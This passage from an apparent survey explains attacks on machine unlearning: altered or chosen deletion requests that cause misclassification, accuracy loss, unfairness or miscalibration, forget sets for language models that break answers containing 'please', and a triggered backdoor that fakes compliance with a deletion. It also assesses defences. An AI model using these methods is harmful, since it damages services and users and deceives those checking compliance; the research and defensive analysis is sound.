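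Suppose the model gives a bird image a score of 5 for "bird", 2 for "dog" and less for everything else. The loss is the difference, 3. If new alterations change the two scores to 4.6 and 2.3, the loss falls to 2.3, so the attacker can tell that the alterations have improved even though the model still predicts "bird". The loss becomes negative once "dog" has the highest score. It stops falling at $-\beta$, and beyond that point the attacker gains nothing by widening the gap between the two scores.

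If the owner uses the second-order update, the attacker substitutes that formula for $U$. The alterations affect the loss only through $\theta_u$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\delta_p}\Psi = \left[\frac{\partial\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde z_p,\theta^*)}{\partial x}\right]^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \Psi(\theta_u),$$

where $\tilde z_p$ is the altered example. The factor on the right is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss. The matrix on the left describes how each pixel of the training image affects that image's own gradient, and hence the owner's update. Qian and colleagues approximate the product with $H^{-1}$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$, which doesn't require storing the matrix.

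The attacker then uses projected gradient descent, as in the slow-down attack. The attacker starts from random alterations and simulates the owner's update at every step. The tests on approximate methods used 180 steps.

The one-parameter model illustrates why such small changes can matter: their effects add up if they all move the parameter in the same direction. With the first-order update and $\tau = 0.1$, lowering one training number by 1 lowers the parameter by 0.1, and lowering all four by 1 lowers it by 0.4. The combined effect of 3,000 equal alterations is 3,000 times that of one if they all have the same sign, but typically only about 55 times if their signs are random, because most of them cancel.

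### How often modification requests succeeded

Qian and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, with birds as targets and "dog" as the chosen label. They randomly selected which training images to alter. When they altered 6 per cent of the training set, the attack succeeded about 76 per cent of the time against the first-order update, 79 per cent against unrolling SGD and 87 per cent against amnesiac unlearning. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the first two methods. Against amnesiac unlearning, noise applied to 10 per cent of the data succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time, so part of the attack's success against that method may come from damage that amnesiac unlearning causes even without an attack.

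In tests with bounds from 4/255 to 32/255, larger alterations made the attack more successful. This was also true for the second-order update. The attack was weaker on 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs, where altering 8 per cent of the images by up to 16/255 gave a success rate of 62.5 per cent.

The attack can also reduce accuracy enough for a model's owner to notice. Qian and colleagues tested it on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented as a list of 2,048 numbers. With 108 altered examples, the attack had a success rate of 77.5 per cent against the first-order update, and accuracy on test data was 88.3 per cent. With 144, the success rate rose to 97.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 77.2 per cent.

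The next table gives the success rate, in per cent, of Qian and colleagues' black-box attack with 8 per cent of CIFAR-10 altered.

| Attacker's substitute | Owner has ResNet-18 | Owner has VGG-16 | Owner has MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80 | 56 | 89 |
| VGG-16 | 84 | 71 | 93 |
| MobileNetV2 | 58 | 43 | 85 |

The owner's network made a large difference. MobileNetV2 was the easiest to attack with every substitute, and VGG-16 was the hardest. MobileNetV2 was also the worst substitute for attacking the other two, which Qian and colleagues attribute to weaker training. Knowing the owner's architecture did not always help, since alterations designed on VGG-16 worked better against ResNet-18 than those designed on ResNet-18. However, all the networks were trained on the same dataset, and a real attacker might have to train a substitute on different data.

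### Who could make such a request

Six per cent of CIFAR-10 is 3,000 images, and the transfer tests altered 4,000. Qian and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as a normal user, but few normal users contribute thousands of images to one model. A company that sold the model's owner a large batch of data could contribute that many, as could a partner organisation such as a hospital, or somebody who had taken over either one's account. An individual could split 3,000 images evenly among 30 accounts, but all 30 would have to request modifications at about the same time.

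It is hard to say how many images an attacker would need against a larger training set. Similar shares of the data were enough on both datasets, although 6 per cent is 3,000 images on CIFAR-10 and only 108 on Dogfish. But the effect of each alteration is proportional to the owner's unlearning rate $\tau$, which was a thousand times higher on Dogfish (0.02) than on CIFAR-10 (0.00002), so the tests cannot separate the effect of the share from that of the number. An owner who chose a lower rate would weaken the attack, but would also remove less of the influence that honest requesters want removed.

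The attacker also needs a believable reason for the changes. Changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 would not hide a face or a credit card number, so an owner who looked at the images could reject the claim that the changes remove private details. Claiming that the changes remove noise is more believable. An owner could also refuse to replace examples with new versions and offer only to delete them whole.

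### Deletion requests for altered copies

Some owners cannot see what a requester has changed. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider a developer who trains a model and gives it to a cloud company to run as a service. The company has test data but no training data, perhaps because privacy rules discourage keeping it. People who want their data deleted must therefore upload a copy, and a dishonest requester can upload an altered one.

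The attacker aims to cause what Hu, Wang and colleagues call over-unlearning, in which the model loses more accuracy than it would after an honest request. For example, if deleting some dog photographs would normally lower accuracy on dogs from 90 to 88 per cent, and deleting altered copies lowers it to 80, the extra 8 points are over-unlearning. The attacker can query the service and see the probability of each class, but doesn't know the network's architecture or parameters.

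In the simplest alteration, the attacker mixes each image with one from another class, hoping the server will unlearn both. When the attacker mixed 2,000 CIFAR-10 airplane images half and half with cat images, accuracy on cats fell 8.1 points further than after an honest request. The method had no effect on two harder datasets, and a weaker mixture with birds, horses or ships lowered accuracy on those classes by at most 0.2 points.

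A more effective attacker pushes each image towards the model's decision boundary, where the model is unsure of the class. In the main tests, the server used Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update and replaced the uploaded images with random noise. This update adds $\tau \nabla \ell(x')$ to the parameters for each uploaded image $x'$, so an image with a larger gradient does more damage. As in the slow-down attack, the gradient is usually larger when the model gives the correct class a lower probability.

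To find the direction of the boundary without access to the model's parameters, the attacker changes one pixel value by a small amount $h$ and observes how a loss $f$, computed from the returned probabilities, responds:

$$g_j = \frac{f(x + \delta + h e_j) - f(x + \delta)}{h}.$$

Here $e_j$ selects the $j$-th value and $\delta$ is the alteration so far. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so testing each once for 2,000 images would take more than 6 million queries. A service that limits or monitors queries could make this stage difficult.

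The attacker can stop just before the boundary or just after it. Stopping before it is harder to detect, because the server's own model still gives the image its correct label. The altered images also looked much like the originals, averaging about 0.97 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical.

Hu, Wang and colleagues tested both versions on a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, pushing airplane images towards "cat". Before unlearning, the model correctly classified 878 of the 1,000 airplanes in the test set. The table shows how many of those it still classified correctly afterwards.

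| Images in the request | Honest request | Altered, before the boundary | Altered, past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 817 | 509 | 538 |
| 2,000 | 708 | 26 | 31 |

With 2,000 images, the model almost stopped recognising airplanes, but the attacker only partly controlled which labels it gave them instead. The model classified 378 airplanes as cats when the images stopped before the boundary and 247 when they crossed it, compared with 5 after an honest request. It also classified many airplanes as ships, and when the images crossed the boundary, it labelled more airplanes as ships (281) than as cats.

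Testing only overall accuracy may miss the attack if there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the model correctly classified 71 test apples before unlearning. It still recognised 54 of them after an honest request, but only 2 after a request with 200 altered apple images. Overall accuracy was 49.7 per cent after the honest request and 49.1 per cent after the attack. A server that tested each class separately would find the damage easily.

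These results may not hold for other networks. With 400 altered images, VGG's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 5.7 points lower than after an honest request, and ResNet's was at most 2.5 points lower. Hu, Wang and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be more vulnerable, but comparing two networks provides little evidence for this. The requester also needs permission to delete up to half of the training images in a class.

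### Small requests that destroy accuracy

*Unlearn and Burn* reports greater damage from requests with only 10 to 100 images. The attacker wants the model to fail on the retained data, which nobody has asked to delete. If $X$ is the set of images in the request and $f$ is the trained model, the attacker solves

$$\max_X L_{\text{retain}}(U(f, X)),$$

where $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on the retained data after unlearning.

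The owner in these tests unlearns by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. A white-box attacker simulates this update and computes how each pixel in the request affects the final loss. The attacker starts from genuine training images, so the altered images look much like valid requests. The attacker must have some of the training data and know which unlearning algorithm the owner uses.

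The other version needs no access to the parameters. The attacker tests the request with random noise added and again with the same noise subtracted, then compares the resulting losses to decide which way to change the images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the retained data, compared with unlearning the unaltered images. Each figure is an average over five forget sets, with the attack's settings tuned for the greatest damage.

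| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

The most damaging white-box attacks cut test accuracy to 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10 per cent, and to 0.4 per cent on ImageNet. The attacker could also concentrate the damage on one CIFAR-10 class while keeping the accuracy loss on the others below 10 points. With ten ImageNet images, the attacker who knew less did more damage on average, which suggests that the white-box search ended far from the best solution in that case.

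*Unlearn and Burn* reports inconsistent black-box results on CIFAR-10. Its abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5 per cent after the attack, and its text gives an accuracy drop of up to 89.6 points on the retained data, but its detailed results show a drop of at most 42.1 points.

The "black-box" attack also makes a demanding assumption, because every step of its search uses the model's loss after unlearning a trial set of images. A real attacker would have to persuade the owner to carry out many trial requests and measure the model after each, or simulate the requests on a substitute model. Images designed on a substitute ResNet-18 still lowered the accuracy of the owner's ResNet-18 by an average of 48.4 points when the request contained 10 images, but by only 3.6 points when it contained 100.

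The attacker needs less knowledge of the unlearning algorithm. *Unlearn and Burn* tested gradient ascent and two variants that also try to preserve performance on the retained data. When 20 images designed for one of these methods were used against another, the largest loss was at least 91 points in every pairing. All three methods belong to the same family, so these results do not show that the attack would work on a method such as SISA.

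An attacker with no training data can build deletion requests from images that start as random pixels or unrelated photographs. In black-box tests on CIFAR-10, requests to delete ten images that began as random pixels lowered the model's accuracy by 67.1 points, and requests to delete ten that began as CIFAR-100 photographs lowered it by 30.7 points.

### Checking requests against stored records

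The obvious defense against false requests is to check that the data were in the training set. This should stop requests that submit random pixels or unrelated photographs, which match no record. Altered copies are harder to reject because an honest person's copy may also differ from the stored one. For example, someone who no longer has the original file might submit a version that a phone or website has compressed.

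*Unlearn and Burn* tested six checks that allow for such differences. Four compared image hashes, short fingerprints that change little when an image changes little. The fifth used a neural network's measure of visual similarity, and the sixth compared pixels directly. The honest requests were training images resaved as JPEGs at various quality levels.

The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious image lies further from its stored original than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attacker could change images without limit, the score exceeded 0.7 in most cases. When the attacker kept the changes small, it often fell well below 0.5, meaning the malicious images tended to be closer to their originals than the honest copies were. A stricter threshold would then reject honest requests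 first. Limiting the changes made the attack only slightly less effective.

Requiring the data in a deletion request to match a training record exactly would stop altered copies. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, and at 32 bytes per image, the hashes for 50,000 training images take up 1.6 megabytes. A developer could compute the hashes before handing the model to a cloud service, which could then check requests without holding any training data. However, the service would reject anyone who had lost the original file. Contributors with accounts could instead identify their data by record number, if someone still keeps the records.

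An owner who has the training data can use the submitted image only as a search query. *Unlearn and Burn* proposes finding the closest stored images and unlearning those instead, so the attacker's pixels never enter the update. If the dataset contains near-duplicates, such as two people's photographs of the same building, the search might return the wrong person's picture, so the owner would have to confirm who contributed it.

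An attacker limited to genuine images can still choose which ones to ask to have deleted. *Unlearn and Burn* tried 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images. Unlearning the most harmful set gave an error rate of 30.9 per cent on the retained data, compared with 3.8 per cent for a normal set.

A service without records could also try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given example. In slides for a conference talk, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) list it with hashing and anomaly detection as a possible defence, but give no test results. Many such tests rely on models being more confident about examples they have trained on. Images pushed to the decision boundary might therefore fail the test, but so might genuine examples that are hard to classify. An altered copy that the model still classified confidently might pass.

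None of these checks stops a modification request like Qian and colleagues', because the original images really are in the training set and the requester openly supplies the replacements. The owner therefore has to judge the replacement images.

### Malicious forget sets for language models

Stored records are less useful for language models, because a requester may want the model to forget facts that appear in many documents. The forget set is then often a collection of questions or sentences about those facts, which need not match any training text. In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of maliciously written forget sets of this kind.

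Their attack exploits a side effect of common unlearning methods. After a model unlearns a book, any mention of the book tends to make it respond as if it does not know the answer. If a user asks who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail to answer either question. The methods also do not distinguish the book's title from the ordinary words around it, so an attacker can repeat a common word throughout the forget set until that word has the same effect.

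Ren and colleagues added phrases such as "Could you please tell me" to about a third of the questions in the forget set, so that the model would fail when other people used the word "please". The added words made up 2.13 per cent of the text. The attacker needs no access to the model and does not have to run any optimisation.

The tests used two open models, LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral v0.3 (7 billion). Both had been fine-tuned on TOFU, a dataset of questions about invented authors, and the owner then unlearned 10 per cent of it. Of the three unlearning methods, gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on retained data, negative preference optimisation is a variant of gradient ascent, and the third trains the model to answer "I don't know". The scores measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduces on questions it should still be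 able to answer, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model and method | Ordinary prompts, honest request | Ordinary prompts, malicious request | Prompts with "please", honest request | Prompts with "please", malicious request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, gradient difference | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 |
| LLaMA, preference optimisation | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 |
| LLaMA, "I don't know" | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
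| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, preference optimisation | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 |

The attack had little effect on ordinary prompts, so an owner who tested only those would probably miss it. The unlearning methods also do considerable damage without an attacker. LLaMA scored 0.926 on prompts with "please" before unlearning, and between 0.496 and 0.732 after an honest request.

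A smaller request did less harm. When the owner used preference optimisation to make LLaMA unlearn 5 per cent of TOFU, the malicious version of the request lowered the score from 0.741 to 0.552. At 10 per cent, the score fell from 0.732 to 0.217. One person is unlikely to account for a tenth of a commercial model's training data, but someone who writes the forget set can make it as long as the owner will accept.

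Filtering the forget set did not help much. When the owner discarded the examples with the highest loss, the average score on prompts with "please" was still only 0.336 for LLaMA and 0.181 for Mistral. Further training on clean data raised LLaMA's average to 0.537 but also brought back some of the knowledge the owner had removed.

Ren and colleagues propose scope-aware unlearning, which adds a term to the training objective:

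$$\min_\theta\; L_u + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{train}}(y \mid x_f \oplus x,\, \theta)\big].$$

$L_u$ is the original unlearning objective, and $x_f \oplus x$ is a prompt from the forget set joined to an ordinary prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$. The model learns to answer the ordinary prompt even when the forget-set prompt contains signals to forget, so the owner doesn't need to know which words the attacker repeated.

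On LLaMA with gradient difference, the defence raised the score under attack from 0.160 to 0.684, about the same as after an honest request. However, the model also reproduced more of the answers it was meant to forget, scoring 0.199 on them instead of 0.008. The defence was much weaker on Mistral, where the score under attack reached only 0.216 with gradient difference.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that the requester only name what the model should forget and that the provider build the forget set. This would prevent the requester from adding "please" to the questions, but a malicious requester could still name a subject that would be harmful to forget.

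A forget set can do harm even when the requester is honest. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that asking a language model to forget things it never learned can damage what it should retain, because answers the model has little confidence in can still produce large gradients. The model's owner could reduce this risk by testing what the model knows before unlearning anything.

*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends malicious requests to models that write out their reasoning before answering. The attacker tries to manipulate both the reasoning and the final answer. The paper states that nobody had studied malicious unlearning attacks on language models before, but Ren and colleagues had done so the previous year.

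In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), the attacker carries out the unlearning. The attacker takes a model with public weights, adds a trigger to part of the forget set, and trains the model to keep answering correctly when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model appears to have forgotten the material and passes standard tests, so the attacker can release it and claim to have complied with a deletion request. Checking incoming requests would not prevent this, because the attacker would do the checking.

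## Requests that delete genuine data chosen to cause errors

Some attackers only choose which genuine training examples to ask the model's owner to delete, without planting data before training or altering anything in their requests. Zhao and colleagues found that this choice alone can make a classifier give a particular input a wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

### How the attacker chooses what to delete

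Suppose the attacker has access to $P$ training examples. For each example $z_p$, a variable $\omega_p$ equals 1 if the attacker asks for its deletion and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the values that minimise a loss on the updated model:

$$\min_{\omega \in \{0,1\}^P} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_u(\omega)).$$

To force a misclassification, $L_{\text{adv}}$ compares class scores in the same way as the loss for modification requests, but it stops decreasing once the chosen label's score equals the score it is compared with.

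With $2^P$ possible forget sets, the attacker cannot try them all, and gradient descent needs small steps, which a yes-or-no variable doesn't allow. Zhao and colleagues therefore let $\omega_p$ take any value from 0 to 1 and pass it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose steepness depends on a constant $\varphi$:

$$s(\omega_p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varphi(2\omega_p - 1)}}.$$

The attacker then simulates the owner's update with each example's contribution multiplied by $s(\omega_p)$. For deletions with the second-order update, this gives

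$$\theta_u = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_{p=1}^{P} s(\omega_p)\, \nabla \ell(z_p, \theta^*).$$

With $\varphi = 10$, the sigmoid turns 0.4 into 0.12, leaves 0.5 unchanged, and turns 0.6 into 0.88 and 0.9 into 0.9997. An example with $\omega_p = 0.6$ therefore counts as 88 per cent deleted in the simulation. The owner can only delete whole examples, so the attacker finally asks the owner to delete every example with $\omega_p \ge 0.5$.

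With a low steepness of $\varphi = 2$, the sigmoid leaves a value of 0.6 at about 0.60, so the simulation may contain many half-deleted examples and differ from what the owner will do. A steeper sigmoid is closer to a yes-or-no choice, but it is almost flat near its ends, so the search can hardly reverse an early decision. With $\varphi = 10$, the slope falls from 5 at $\omega_p = 0.5$ to 0.007 at 0.9.

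Suppose the attacker wants to raise the parameter above 5 in the one-parameter model with data 2, 3, 4 and 11. Fully deleting each number changes the simulated parameter by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and $-1.5$ respectively, so gradient descent raises $\omega_p$ for the first three and lowers it for the 11. The attacker then asks to delete three-quarters of the data, because the objective doesn't limit the size of the request.

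Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Challenging Forgets*, use a similar relaxation to search for worst-case forget sets, but require the values to add up to a fixed number $m$. They replace any set of values that breaks this rule with the nearest set that satisfies it. With $m = 2$, for example, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 become 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. In the one-parameter model, an attacker with this limit would delete the 2 and the 3.

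Unlearning updates based on influence functions make it easier to search for damaging deletions, because they compute every gradient at the original parameters and add up the results. Under retraining, the effect of one deletion depends on the others. For example, if four numbers have a mean of 5 and include a 2 and a 3, deleting only the 3 raises the mean by 0.67, but deleting it after the 2 raises the mean by 1.5.

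### How often chosen deletions succeeded

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on Diabetes, a set of 70,692 health survey responses. The table gives the attack success rate over ten trials, in each of which the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label.

| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random deletion | Diabetes, chosen deletion | CIFAR-10, random deletion | CIFAR-10, chosen deletion |
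|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 4% | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Second-order | 6% | 100% | 10% | 82% |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 100% | 6% | 78% |
| Amnesiac | 8% | 98% | 4% | 74% |

The large difference between the columns shows that most of the errors come from the choice of examples rather than the loss of data. The paper's main text does not state what share of the data the attacker deleted, so the tests do not show how large a request the attack needs.

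Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later replicated Zhao and colleagues' attack in *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*. They used a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100 and deleted 5 per cent of the training data, or 2,500 images. The attack's success rate was between 80 and 90 per cent against the four methods in the table. Test accuracy fell by at most 4.6 percentage points, and did not fall with the second-order update, so an owner who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. However, the network's accuracy was below 50 per cent even before the deletion, so the result may not carry over to a well-trained model.

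Some of the errors may come from the approximate updates rather than the missing data, so a model retrained without the same examples might still classify the target correctly. Zhao and colleagues' attack also worked against SISA, which does retrain, but it succeeded less often.

### Which inputs and datasets are easiest to attack

Deleting examples from a single class makes that class under-represented. Zhao and colleagues deleted examples only from the class under attack, removing 1 to 5 per cent of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 25 per cent on Diabetes. The attack became more successful as they deleted a larger share. Random deletion from the same class had little effect, even though 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 is half the images in one class.

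These are large requests for an individual. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and 25 per cent of Diabetes could be up to 17,700 survey responses. If each response came from a different person, the attacker would need thousands of accomplices or control of an organisation that collected the responses.

A successful request also affects inputs similar to its target. After each successful attack, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the updated model also misclassified the test inputs that the network represented most similarly to the target. In groups of 50, the success rate was still 100 per cent on Diabetes with unrolling SGD and 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 with amnesiac unlearning. An attacker who targets one photograph of a person might therefore cause the model to misclassify other photographs of that person.

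The success rate was lower for randomly chosen groups of inputs, but Zhao and colleagues still call it impressive. This makes the attack look less precise. If a deletion causes errors on unrelated inputs, the owner is more likely to find them in an ordinary test.

Redundant data offer some protection, because deleting a photograph matters less if the training set contains many others like it. Similarly, deleting one of an input's neighbours does not change a nearest-neighbour vote if the remaining neighbours still produce the same result. To test the effect of redundancy, Zhao and colleagues divided each class into clusters of similar examples and kept either 10 or 50 per cent of each cluster. They then deleted the same number of examples, between 2 and 10, from every cluster. The attack was more successful on the smaller, less redundant datasets.

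This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy, because the datasets also differ in size by a factor of five, so the same number of deletions removes five times as large a share of the smaller one. A fairer test would keep dataset size constant and vary only how similar the examples are.

### Attacks prepared on a substitute model

An attacker who cannot see the owner's model can use a substitute model to choose which data to request deleted. The next table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 when any wrong label counts as a success, which is easier to achieve than a specific wrong label.

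| Attacker's substitute | Owner has ResNet-18 | Owner has VGG-16 | Owner has MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98% | 72% | 100% |

Requests designed on other networks worked least well against MobileNetV2, but it was the easiest network to attack in the tests of modification requests, so no architecture was safest against both kinds of request.

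The attacker does not need to know which unlearning method the model's owner uses either. On the Diabetes dataset, requests designed for one of the first-order, second-order and unrolling methods forced the chosen label 88 to 100 per cent of the time when the owner used another of the three. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the updated models having similar decision boundaries. All three methods add or subtract gradients of the deleted examples, so they are likely to respond similarly to the same requests.

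### Deletions that make a model less fair

Deletions can also harm a whole group. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants that researchers often use to study predictions of reoffending. When they randomly deleted up to half of the white defendants, who were the smaller of the two groups in the test, the model became less fair by two measures.

The first measure, demographic parity, compares how often the model makes a positive prediction for each group. The second, equalised odds, makes the comparison separately for people with the same true outcome. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, write the condition as

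$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = a, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = b, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true outcome, and $a$ and $b$ the two groups. For example, suppose a model wrongly predicts reoffending for 45 per cent of black defendants who do not reoffend and for 20 per cent of white defendants who do not. The gap for $y = 0$ is then 25 percentage points.

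The COMPAS result required no optimisation, so a model could become less fair by accident as well as through an attack, for example if one group used its right to erasure more often than another. An attacker who relied on random deletion would need very many requests.

Qian and colleagues therefore design the deletions deliberately. Their attacker targets models that make predictions about students and solves

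$$\max_{D_u}\; L_{\text{fair}}(D \setminus D_u; \theta_u) - \lambda L_{\text{train}}(D \setminus D_u; \theta_u).$$

Here $D_u$ is the data to delete. The first term measures how differently the updated model treats the two groups, and the second penalises a loss of accuracy that the owner might notice. The attacker may delete whole student records or only part of each record. Qian and colleagues report that the attack worked on several educational datasets.

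Their loss for individual fairness compares every student in one group with every student in the other who has the same true label, and averages the squared differences between the model's scores. This loss can increase without harm to either group. Suppose each group contains two students, all four have the same label, and the model gives one student in each group a score of 1 and the other a score of 3. The groups fare equally well, but the differences between the four pairs are 0, 2, $-2$ and 0, so the loss is 2.

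Averaging the differences before squaring them would give zero here, because the 2 and the $-2$ cancel. Qian and colleagues say their group fairness loss lets such differences offset each other. But the printed formula averages absolute differences, which cannot cancel, and gives 1. An attacker who used it could choose deletions that widen the spread of scores within both groups instead of the gap between them.

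### Tampering with requests that arrive one at a time

In the attacks described so far, the attacker submits all the requests at once. Zhao and colleagues also study a sequential attack, in which the model's owner receives requests from many people over time and updates the model after each. The attacker owns no training data but alters a few of the requests that other people send, which requires a different kind of access, such as control of the service that passes requests to the owner.

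Zhao and colleagues model the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process, in which someone makes repeated choices and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state at step $t$ is the current parameters $\theta_t$ and the incoming request $u_t$. The attacker's action is to choose whether to attack ($k_t = 1$) or not ($k_t = 0$) and, if attacking, what small alteration $a_t$ to make.

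The attacker alters the new data in requests to add or replace an example. The attacker also turns requests to delete an example into modifications, so the owner replaces the example with a slightly altered copy. The person who asked for the deletion may believe the data are gone, but the model still depends on a near-identical version.

The cost at each step is the squared distance between the updated model and the attacker's target model $\theta_{\text{tar}}$. The attacker minimises the expected total

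$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_{\text{tar}}\|_2^2\right] + \sum_t k_t,$$

where $\gamma$ gives less weight to later steps. Each altered request adds 1 to the total, so the attacker should alter one only if this reduces the present and later costs by more than 1.

For example, suppose the parameter is 5, the attacker's target is 4, and the owner uses the first-order update with $\tau = 0.1$. An honest request to delete the 2 would raise the parameter to 5.3 and make the cost $1.3^2 = 1.69$. If the attacker changes it to a request to replace the 2 with 1.5, the parameter falls to 4.95 and the cost is 0.90. Most of this reduction comes from preventing the deletion, since leaving the parameter at 5 would lower the cost to 1. The immediate reduction of 0.79 is less than 1, so the attack is worthwhile only if it also lowers later costs enough.

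The attacker must decide whether and how to alter each request before seeing the next. A neural network, called the policy, takes the current state and produces an alteration and a probability $p_t$. The attacker alters the request if $p_t \ge 0.5$. Zhao and colleagues train the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method for actions that can take any value in a range.

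To train the policy, the attacker must also forecast future requests without knowing their true distribution $P$. The attacker estimates $P$ from the requests seen so far, finds the best policy for the estimate $\hat P$, acts once, and updates the estimate when the next request arrives. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues simplified this by training the policy only once, on data from before the attack.

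Their Theorem 2 bounds what the attacker loses by relying on the estimate. Let $J$ be the total cost under the true distribution, $\Phi^*$ the best policy for $P$ and $\hat\Phi^*$ the best policy for $\hat P$. Then

$$|J(\Phi^*) - J(\hat\Phi^*)| \le \upsilon\,\Omega\,\big(L_1(L_2\zeta + 2) + \Psi L_2 \zeta\big).$$

Here $\upsilon$ is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $\hat P$, which is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If $\hat P$ had the same shape as $P$ but placed every request 0.1 too high, the distance would be 0.1. The other symbols are constants that depend on the loss and the update method, so halving the error in the estimate halves the bound.

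The theorem only compares the best policy with one based on an estimate. It does not show that the attack succeeds, because even the best policy could leave the model far from the target. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and that the attacker finds the best policy for the estimated distribution, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

The estimate may also improve slowly, because in the worst case the Wasserstein error of an estimate from $n$ observations with $d$ features shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. With the 57 features of Adult, one of the datasets in the tests, halving the error could take $2^{57}$ times as many requests. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions, so an attacker would probably do better, but the theorem gives no figure. The model of the problem also treats each request as independent of earlier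 ones, but a news report about a company might prompt many similar deletion requests at once.

Zhao and colleagues tested the sequential attack on a synthetic dataset, on Adult, and on images of the digits 1 and 7. Each test used a mix of 300 additions, deletions and modifications, and the owner used the first-order update. When the attacker altered every request, the model moved steadily closer to the target. It did not approach the target when the attacker added random noise or did nothing. Altering only the requests selected by the policy brought the model almost as close as altering them all.

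These results are distances between parameters, not error rates, and a short distance does not guarantee the errors the attacker wants. For a linear classifier without a constant term, doubling every weight moves the parameters a long way but changes no predicted class. A much smaller move in another direction can change the class of an input near the boundary. The target models came from the static attack, so a victim model that reached its target exactly would make the same errors, but the tests do not show how close it must get to make them.

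An owner could stop this tampering more easily than the static attack. If people signed their requests digitally, any alteration in transit would invalidate the signature. The owner could also send each person a confirmation of what had been done, which would reveal whether a deletion request had been changed to a modification.

### Changing the model's confidence instead of its label

In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study deletions that make the model overconfident or underconfident without changing its predicted labels. This can matter when a person acts on the model's confidence. For example, a clinic might send a skin image to a specialist only when the classifier is unsure, so the specialist would never see an image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

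To make a model underconfident, the attacker chooses deletions that minimize a loss equal to the difference between the model's highest and second-highest probabilities for the target input. For example, the loss falls from 0.85 to 0.03 if these probabilities change from 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.48 and 0.45. The loss stays at zero if the second label overtakes the first, so minimizing it does not by itself preserve the predicted label. A second loss term helps preserve the label by making the target's probabilities resemble those of typical inputs with the same predicted label, which also makes the change look more natural.

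The attacker again relaxes the yes-or-no choices to values between 0 and 1. The attacker looks for deletions whose combined update points in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, rather than simulating the complete update at every step. Qian and colleagues repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the best result to lower the risk of getting stuck with a poor early choice.

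They measure the damage by the expected calibration error. This measure groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions. If a model makes 100 predictions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 right, the error is 0.1.

The next table shows this error for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the first-order update and an attack that combines overconfidence and underconfidence. Softmax means the network's ordinary probabilities. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout average several predictions, and the last three methods correct the probabilities after training.

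| Method of estimating confidence | Before deletion | After random deletion | After chosen deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
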